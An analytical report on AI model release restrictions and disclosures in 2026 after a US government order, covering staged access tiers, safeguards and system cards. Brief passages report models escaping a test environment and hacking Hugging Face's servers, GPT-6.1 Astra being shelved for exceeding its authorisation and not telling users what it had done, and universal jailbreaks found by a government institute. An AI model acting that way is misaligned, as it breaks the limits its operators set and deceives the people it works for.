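Developers kept releasing their best models to the public after 12 June, usually within two weeks of announcing them. GPT-5.6 is the only new model that a developer is known to have restricted at the government's request. Companies restricted several other models on their own initiative, but Anthropic had already done the same in April, before the order.

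The table compares the main releases of 2026. Days run from the public announcement to general availability, and a model counts as available even if customers have to pay for it.

| Model | Date | First recipients | Days to general availability | Who initiated the limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the order* | | | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing partners | Never; the public got Fable 5 after 63 days | Developer | Could help attackers find software flaws |
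| Gemma 4 (Google, open model) | April | Anyone | 0 | No limit | None |
| Kimi K2.7 (Chinese) | In use by June | No known limit | Not known | No known limit | None |
| GPT-5.5 | On sale by June | Ordinary customers | Not known | No known limit | None |
| OpenAI's cyber version of GPT-5.5 | Before June | Vetted researchers, government and corporate partners | No general release | Developer | Keep hacking abilities from attackers |
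| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | All users | 0, then offline from 12 June to 1 July | Government order | Foreign military use |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | No general release | Developer, then government order | Hacking abilities, then foreign military use |
| *After the order* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | 13 | Government request | Security testing |
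| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | All users | 0 | No limit | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | No known limit | No known delay | No known limit | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | All users | 0 | No limit | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations | A few, as planned | Developer, as far as is known | Hacking abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Nobody | Never released | Developer | Did not reliably stay within its instructions |
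| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted cybersecurity partners | 13 | Developer | Prevent misuse by hackers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | A few verified security customers | No general release | Developer | Hacking abilities |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | All users | 0 | No limit | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | No known limit | No known delay | No known limit | None |

The date given for Claude Opus 5 is when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, published the model's scores in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, again only to organisations it had vetted.

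### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* lists Apple, Google and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the members, and points out that nothing required Anthropic to hold the model back. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives about 50 partners in April and about 150 more in June, but Katherine Forrest put the first group at about 20.

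Anthropic had little reason in April to fear that the government would restrict its releases. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that aimed to leave AI companies largely free. Even after the Mythos announcement, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at RUSI, told GZERO Media that a federal requirement to limit releases seemed unlikely. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that dispute was about the military's use of its models rather than sales to other customers.

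A company that wanted to avoid officials' attention would also have made its announcement more quietly. Three days after the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called finance leaders together to discuss what Mythos could do to banks.

Anthropic's stated reason fits what it did next. It had said it would offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and it released Fable 5 two months later. President Trump had ordered the voluntary framework only a week before the release. A company worried mainly about officials would probably have waited to see the framework.

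Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview despite the limit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, still had no access weeks after the announcement.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company knew it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect officials to approve customers one by one or limit the first group to about 20.

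The request came from the White House's science and technology policy office and its national cyber director's office, Quartz reported. The two offices wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. A source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos 5, which was still offline. On 24 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly to check that agencies across the government had examined and approved the model.

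Altman told his staff about the limit in a memo the same day, Thursday. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Information, which broke the story. The preview opened on Friday 26 June. Partners could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and Codex, its coding tool, but it was not available in ChatGPT.

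Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers vary. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent officials names and they gave feedback. Altman's memo is probably the best guide, because he was telling his own staff how the process would work. Under any of these accounts, a customer that officials disliked would be unlikely to get access.

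OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It complied because it thought this was the fastest route to a broad release. Officials had already expressed support for one if further testing raised no concerns. This matches Bernanke's theory of waiting, since OpenAI could expect an answer within weeks and gave up little by waiting.

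The government then cleared the wider release, and OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch, so some of the delay was useful.

It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the request. In the same announcement, it justified "a phased release" by saying that the model was much more capable than earlier ones and that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might misuse it. But OpenAI wrote this after officials had made their request, and it hasn't published its earlier plan. The company describes its cooperation as voluntary, although the government had just shut down a competitor's models.

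The limit also covered two smaller, cheaper models, Terra and Luna. By OpenAI's account, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If GPT-5.5 was safe enough to stay on sale, keeping Terra from the public for 13 days probably did little for security. However, OpenAI also reported that all three new models got much better at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason, and a lower price makes attacks cheaper. Restricting the two smaller models is the part of the episode that looks most like excessive caution, though officials may have been responsible rather than OpenAI.

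### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI itself appears to have set the limits on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that selected organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

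No government request to limit Astra is publicly known. Officials may well have seen the model before its release, since OpenAI had promised in June to help them develop a repeatable process for future releases. But OpenAI itself rated Astra as critically dangerous, and that is enough to explain a delay of a few days without any government threat.

In September, several AI executives called for the industry to slow down, but none named a model that would be delayed as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Within weeks, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but because of a specific defect. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

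That explanation is plausible. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that exceeds its instructions can do real harm, so holding it back isn't a chilling effect, even if fear of the government was part of the reason. Such a model is also a worse product, because few companies want an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

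OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and restarted it after cutting off the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The short gap suggests that the company was repairing a model rather than waiting for official scrutiny to ease. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it feared a restriction, it would have had similar reasons to withhold a more capable successor.

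### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google titled the page "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that people on the free version of Gemini still couldn't use it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* listed the cheapest US subscription that included it at $20 a month.

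The government took part in testing Argon, but there is no sign that it asked Google to limit the release. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google was taking part in the administration's voluntary process for pre-release access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* adds that the public would have to wait until Google finished testing the model with government agencies and trusted partners. Officials could therefore have affected the date without requesting a delay.

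By May, before the June order, Google had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, test its models, as had Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar agreements earlier, and the centre had run over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Google changed how it released its main model. In July it made Gemini 3.6 Flash free to everyone and kept only a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in a limited pilot, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*. In September it again paired a new Flash model with a restricted cyber version, SiliconANGLE reported. With Argon, however, Google gave the general-purpose model itself to vetted partners first.

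The threat of a restriction could explain this change, but so could the differences between Argon and Google's earlier top models. Argon is larger, and Google says it is much better at finding and repairing critical software flaws. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, told CNBC that starting this way gave the company more confidence and got the model to defenders sooner, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google also had a commercial reason to announce Argon before it could offer the model widely. It had missed a release planned for June and fallen behind its competitors, and an early announcement let it publish strong benchmark results two weeks sooner.

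### Did the order make developers more cautious?

Developers staged releases more often after the order than before it. Before 12 June, the only general-purpose models in the table that started with a restricted group were Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the public got a safeguarded version of Mythos 5 the same day. Afterwards, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all started with a restricted group. But the models also became better at hacking during those months, which would have led to more staging even without the order. Three companies and a handful of major releases are too few to separate the two effects by counting.

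Anthropic is the only developer that has received an order, and the order did not deter it from launching models publicly. It made Fable 5.1 generally available on launch day, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and did the same with Fable 5.2 in November. However, in June Anthropic had promised officials expanded early access to its models, so officials may have raised any objections privately before these launches.

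The count of days can also miss private testing. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article, reports that selected partners had used Fable 5.2 for some time before its announcement. Early customers such as the payments company Stripe had also tried Fable 5 before June. Suppose one developer announces a model, tests it with partners for two weeks and then opens it to everyone, while another does the same testing in secret and announces the model at the end. The table would show 14 days for the first model and none for the second, even though the public waits equally long for both. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would probably test in secret, so staging that results from fear may be especially hard to detect.

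Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A company very afraid of another order would probably have left the blocks in place. But the figure comes from Anthropic, and it could mean either that the company now accepts more risk or that its classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests.

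The two open-weight or Chinese models in the table came out before the order, so they can't show whether such releases continued as usual while American companies became more cautious. That comparison would be useful because anyone can download open-weight models and American officials have less power over Chinese ones. EWeek's *Google’s Recent AI Announcements Expand Gemini Across Work, Health, and Defense* dates Gemma 4 to April, and Anthropic was already using Kimi K2.7 in its comparisons in June. GZERO Media cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models were also about seven months behind American ones in the spring. Their developers may release models freely because those models are less dangerous, not because they have less to fear from Washington.

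### How access tiers work

Most of the permanent limits in the table are access tiers, like the one that separates Mythos from Fable. An organisation that wants the less restricted version of a model goes through roughly these steps:

1. The organisation applies. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google takes requests through its cloud sales teams.
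2. The developer investigates the applicant. Google checks an organisation's security history and its record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.
3. The organisation identifies the people who will use the model. Google requires each of them to log in individually, with a method that resists phishing. Only internal teams that work on cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing may have access, and the organisation must keep track of what they do.
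4. The developer turns off some of the safeguards. Anthropic does this by subject, so a biologist can get a version that answers advanced biology questions but still blocks hacking.
5. The developer monitors use and enforces its terms. Google allows work such as malware analysis and authorised attack simulations, but partners may not share or resell access.

OpenAI had a similar scheme before June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Its Daybreak programme now has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for customers who test systems with authorised attacks.

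A developer can also stage a release within a tier. On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few verified Red customers, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks. At the same time, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole Red tier, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* describes the new safeguards, including stricter identity checks and a requirement that the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work.

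Ordinary users get the same model with classifiers that screen their requests. If a request concerns hacking, dangerous biology or copying the model's abilities, Fable's classifiers send it to an older, weaker model, and Anthropic tells the user. In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 at first passed on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a chemist would have encountered the switch constantly, while a bookkeeper might never have noticed it.

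OpenAI's GPT-5.6 pauses partway through an answer if a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk area. A larger model then reviews the conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if that model classifies it as dangerous. Repeated warnings can lead the company to examine the user's other conversations. A customer with a harmless request may therefore face a delay or a refusal, whereas Anthropic's customer gets a worse answer.

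Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It can't recognise an attack spread over many separate requests unless it can look back at them. The company promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Some businesses had previously paid for a guarantee that Anthropic would keep nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now close together. In September, Anthropic introduced safeguards that it said protected customers as well as keeping no data would, which removed one reason for businesses to avoid the models.

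Some vetted tiers are unrelated to danger. According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, OpenAI offers Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for legal research, only to eligible business customers through what it calls a Trusted Access Program. The product searches case law and drafts briefs, so the limit is probably commercial. Enterprise-only deployment alone is therefore poor evidence that a company fears misuse or the government.

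### Complying with an order that covers only foreigners

Better identity checks could spare a developer the total shutdown that Anthropic faced in June. Vetting organisations wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it knew, but had to disable that model too, presumably because an American company can employ engineers from any country.

To comply more narrowly, a developer would have to record in advance whether each user was a US citizen or permanent resident, and link every request to a particular person, including requests from automated agents. It could then close only the foreign users' accounts when an order arrived. Google requires individual logins, which provide part of such a system, but its published rules don't include a nationality check.

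Nationality checks could make developers less likely to hold back. In the earlier invented example, a suspension cost $900 million and a staged release cost $160 million, so a developer would stage a model if it thought the risk of suspension was above 17.8%. Suppose Americans account for 60% of its sales and nationality checks let it keep serving them. An order against foreigners would then cost it only $360 million, and it would stage the model only if it thought the risk was above 44.4%. At a risk of 25%, the developer would stage the model if it had no nationality checks, but launch immediately if it did.

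The end of the June suspension somewhat supports this idea. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable 5, so officials were evidently more comfortable with known customers than anonymous ones.

Nationality checks would help only if officials really wanted to exclude foreigners. In June they seem to have wanted Fable 5 offline for Americans as well, and they could write the next order to cover everyone. Checks also drive away users who don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot. And if orders against foreigners did less damage to American businesses, officials might issue them more often, which would hurt customers in allied countries.

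### What restricted access costs everyone else

People outside a restricted access tier can benefit from it. Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber to customers, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated the flaws as serious and began to fix them, making everyone who uses the browser safer. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

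Restricted access mostly hurts defenders without access. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is strongest when the open models are nearly as good as the restricted one. If the restricted model is far ahead, attackers can't match it with open models, and keeping it from them also protects defenders.

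Small organisations have the hardest time qualifying. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program as a service for cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. A small clinic without a security team doesn't fit that description as easily as a hospital that has one, even though the clinic may be easier to attack. Applying also costs a small firm more relative to its size. In a hypothetical case, an application that takes $20,000 of staff time would cost $20 per engineer at a bank with 1,000 engineers and $4,000 per engineer at a consultancy with five.

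The restrictions also affect businesses that use only the public models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI put safeguards on even Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, which developers use for large volumes of simple requests. A company that checks software for flaws or processes results from a chemistry laboratory might now get refusals, slower answers or a review of its account. These problems continue after general availability, so the 13 days in the table understate how much the restrictions on GPT-5.6 affect such a company.

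Early access also gives the chosen customers an advantage over their competitors. Two weeks with GPT-5.6 probably didn't matter much, but Project Glasswing's first partners had Mythos-level abilities for 63 days before the public did. When a developer picks the partners, a company that misses out can ask why or go to another developer. In June the government had a say in the choice, and critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan objected that it had published no criteria and offered no appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". OpenAI never named the 20 or so companies it started with, so excluded businesses couldn't find out whether their competitors had access.

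## What developers publish about their models' capabilities

About 20 companies could try GPT-5.6 in June, while everyone else had to rely on what OpenAI published about it. Developers usually publish a new model's system card alongside a launch post written mainly for customers. So far, these documents mostly haven't become shorter, vaguer or less alarming, as would be expected if the June order had made developers more secretive. However, governments now learn some things that the public doesn't.

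### GPT-5.6 in June and July

OpenAI published a launch post and system card for GPT-5.6 with the June preview, when it still wanted the government's agreement to a wider release, and a second pair with the general release in July. In June, OpenAI promised "an expanded suite of evaluation results" once the model was broadly available. It published those results in the second launch post, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

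| | June launch post | July launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 named | 39 results in 11 groups |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | 2 | 4 |
| Biology and health benchmarks | 1 | 4 |
| Working attacks | Parts of an attack on Chromium and Firefox, but no complete one | Working attacks on 33.7% of the known flaws in one test |
| Claims to be the best | OpenAI's "strongest model yet"; top score on a coding test | State of the art in coding, office work, cybersecurity and science |
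| Danger threshold | Below Critical for cybersecurity | Below Critical for cybersecurity and biology |
| Promised for later | More benchmark results | No further set of results |

Most of the test results that OpenAI held back until July were harmless, including those for management consulting, financial analysis, web browsing and reading long documents. The June post covered coding as well as biology and cybersecurity, the two subjects most likely to worry officials. A company trying to avoid their attention would have held back the biology and cybersecurity results and published the harmless ones. OpenAI probably waited because scores for office work help to sell a model, and hardly anyone could buy GPT-5.6 in June.

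OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) contained more alarming results than the launch post. OpenAI ran seven biology tests and six cybersecurity tests, and also published findings from two outside groups. The flagship model, Sol, scored 55.5% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, compared with an average of 22.1% for human virologists. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, concluded that the model could substantially help some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, reported that Sol had found unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let users with read-only access delete data from a popular database system. OpenAI published these results two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

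OpenAI also reported how close Sol came to carrying out real attacks. In a test called ExploitGym, a model is given a known software flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. Within two hours, Sol succeeded in 24.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15.1%. Within six hours, Sol succeeded in 33.7%. Sol also found promising flaws in browsers and other well-protected software, but never produced a complete attack against them. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below Critical, a level for models that can, for example, break into many such systems without human help.

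That rating could reassure officials, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise it. But the company also published details that made the model look more dangerous. GPT-5.5 could use one flaw only to crash a program, while Sol turned the same flaw into a building block for an attack. OpenAI also rated the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, one level below Critical, which it had never done for a small model. Given that rating, the June limits on Terra and Luna look less excessive than they did based on the models' modest general performance.

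OpenAI changed some of its tests after publishing its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) in April, before the order. It introduced a harder set of 63 hacking challenges and replaced two tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, because one had become too easy and the other contained unsolvable problems. Developers can hide a jump in ability by changing their tests, but OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on the new hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% and Sol scored 96.7%, so readers could still measure the improvement.

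The strongest evidence against a chilling effect is in the July card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI added a section on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In every round, the institute had found jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and these were universal, meaning that they work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks but added that the institute expected to find more. A month earlier, by Anthropic's account, Anthropic had lost its two best models because of a much narrower jailbreak. A developer afraid of provoking officials would probably have left this section out.

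OpenAI left it out in June. The card doesn't date the tests, so OpenAI may not have had the institute's results by then. But publishing them was also safer in July, after the government agreed to the release.

The scientists Kempner surveyed had softened their language after their grants came under attack. OpenAI changed at least one passage in the opposite direction, making it less reassuring. In June it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the July version of that passage, it claimed only that they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably attacking well-protected targets on their own, though it kept the earlier wording in the card's introduction.

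Some information is missing from both cards. OpenAI wrote four scenarios in which a model helps create a new biological threat, and showed them only to selected outside experts because the details might help attackers. It also has a fuller internal report on its safeguards. Publishing either could plausibly do harm, so withholding them looks more like ordinary caution than a chilling effect.

### Anthropic's models and GPT-6 Astra

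In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser, which was probably the most striking claim of the year. Developers' claims didn't become more modest after the June order, which suggests that it hadn't frightened them. OpenAI advertised its lead in cybersecurity in July, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September and reported 81 new flaws in Firefox in November.

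The July claim went further than some of OpenAI's own results supported. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a browser component, OpenAI's table listed Sol at 73.5%, Mythos Preview at 74.2% and Mythos 5 at 78%. A company that wanted to look harmless would be unlikely to claim a lead in hacking, especially when a competitor had a higher score. OpenAI also ran its hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so it advertised abilities that ordinary customers couldn't fully use.

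This table shows that a developer doesn't fully control what the public knows about its models. Most people had no access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but a competitor's launch post included scores for both. Anyone can also test a model once it is on general sale.

Safeguards make it harder for outsiders to check a model's capabilities. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genetics benchmark because the model refused most of the questions. Anthropic had blocked most biology requests before the June order, so the order didn't cause that omission. But if fear of another order leads a developer to make its classifiers stricter, outsiders will be less able to measure what the model can do, even if the developer's system card is as long as before.

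OpenAI took a risk by publicly rating Astra as Critical. An official had already singled out models at the level of Mythos in June, so the company could expect the rating to attract attention. The risk was limited, though, because officials who tested the model would probably have discovered its abilities anyway, and OpenAI's own policy commits it to rating its models. A frightening rating also advertises the model, at least to customers who need a powerful security tool.

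The launch documents provide little evidence that developers now show less. They are better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry, because GPT-5.6 is the only model that its developer described both during and after a government limit.

### A decline that began before the order

Companies were already becoming less transparent before June 2026. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they describe their training data and their models' basic design and effects after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score in December 2025 was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

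The fall in the average exaggerates the decline. The researchers scored four companies for the first time, and all did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 50, so roughly half of the drop seems to come from the choice of companies. The researchers also changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse and two, IBM and Writer, did significantly better.

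Stricter marking can't so easily explain why fewer companies cooperated. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report about themselves in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that didn't in 2025, although it still ranked second among the six companies scored every year since 2023. OpenAI and Meta, the top two of those six in 2023, were the bottom two in 2025.

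The June order can't have caused any of this, because the models behind the scores all came out at least several months before it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists these models, which include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained. Competition and lawsuits over training data probably explain more of the decline than fear of being shut down does.

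A further fall in the next edition would therefore be weak evidence of a chilling effect unless it was much faster than the earlier one. Even then, the total score could mislead, because much of the index covers subjects that are unlikely to alarm officials, such as training data. A company could lose only a few points if it stopped publishing its models' hacking results, but many if it stopped discussing copyright.

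### Discoveries by unreleased models

Developers have also published impressive work by models that nobody outside the company can use. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so the company could get credit for the discoveries without releasing the model. This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of hiding capabilities. It is weaker evidence about whether developers hide dangerous capabilities, because most new theorems are of no use in an attack.

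Anthropic has also published research on cryptography, a more sensitive subject. On 30 November it described a way for a future quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government chose to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, explains that the attack is faster than earlier ones only in theory. Against the versions in use, it is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to matter. A group of 21 independent cryptographers estimated that it would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

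Unreleased Claude models produced research that Anthropic sent in draft to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Anthropic published the papers two weeks later so that other researchers could check them.

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued their joint statement on weaknesses in other cryptography, but this time they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

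These two announcements covered the same subject, Anthropic was involved in both, and it had told the government about both in advance. They differed mainly in how much harm the details could do. Anthropic published the attack that nobody could use and withheld the methods that might become useful to attackers. If it had been withholding results because they sounded alarming, it would have had a reason to withhold the first attack too.

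Pressure from the press may have affected the first announcement. The Guardian had reported two days earlier that AI companies were holding back important discoveries in cryptography, and the rumours spread over the weekend. However, Anthropic had already circulated its drafts by then, so it was probably planning to publish anyway.

The government may have had more influence over the second announcement, since the companies had consulted officials about it and the NSA had reportedly asked them to pause such research. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may make it harder for independent cryptographers to use the models for legitimate work.

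### Why developers keep publishing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some disclosure since January 2026. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risks, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. A developer that breaks the law or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

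SB 53 applies when a developer makes a model available to others for use, so a preview for selected customers probably counts. OpenAI may therefore have had to publish some risk results in June. But the law requires only summaries, not six cybersecurity tests or a public claim to lead the field in hacking. These voluntary disclosures are better evidence of whether there is a chilling effect, because a developer would probably publish the required ones even if it was very worried about government restriction.

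The California law also lets a developer remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These descriptions could help outsiders detect some effects of government pressure. It would be a warning sign if developers began to cite national security much more often, though they might do so because their models had become more dangerous.

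New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Unless companies were already preparing for the act, it can't explain much of what they published in 2026.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They have to publish only a summary of each report, and only where doing so is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

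Developers would publish a lot even without these laws. Customers want to compare models before paying, and OpenAI's July post repeatedly compares cost and speed as well as ability. Companies that sell only to businesses also scored considerably higher on the Transparency Index than the others, according to Stanford CRFM. Investors want evidence that a company is keeping up with its competitors. Researchers want credit for discoveries, and other scientists won't accept a claimed breakthrough in mathematics or cryptography unless they can check it.

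These incentives are strongest for abilities that make money or win admiration, and much weaker for unflattering results, such as a test showing how easily someone can get around a model's safeguards. If a chilling effect is developing, it is more likely to affect reports of failed safeguards than benchmark scores.

### Information that reaches governments first

Governments now learn a lot about new models before the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic show American officials their models early. OpenAI says it let Britain's testers read the exact rules that GPT-5.6's safeguards enforce, along with the reasoning of the model that applies them. In California, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the public doesn't normally see these summaries.

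Early government access doesn't necessarily mean that the public is learning less. Information would have shifted from the public to governments if developers had stopped publishing something and given it only to officials, but the GPT-5.6 documents contain no clear example of this. The government had early access, and the public still got two system cards and 39 benchmark results. Government testing can also add to what the public knows. Readers of the July card learned about the jailbreaks only because the British institute had found them.

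The withheld cryptographic methods come closest to such a shift. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish the details once people have had time to fix it, so withholding the methods until most systems are safe would be an ordinary delay. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't announced whether they will publish them after the switch to new encryption. Until they publish, outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or learn from how the models found them.

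Developers can also leave the public less informed by releasing models later, because they normally publish a system card only when they release the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had recently pushed back its schedule for frontier releases, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, instead of three, the public learns what the model can do three months later, even if the system card is just as detailed.

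## What insiders, securities filings and court records say

Outsiders can measure how long a developer waited before releasing a model, but they usually have to guess why. People inside the companies may know, and some have discussed it in interviews, essays, court papers and documents for investors. However, the most direct claim that developers were holding back out of fear came from someone at a consultancy.

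### The claim that rivals kept models in reserve

WIRED published *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* on 17 June, five days after the export order. In it, Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the cybersecurity consultancy TPO Group, said that companies close behind Anthropic "probably have the capabilities, too" and were "holding them in reserve" while they watched how the government treated Anthropic.

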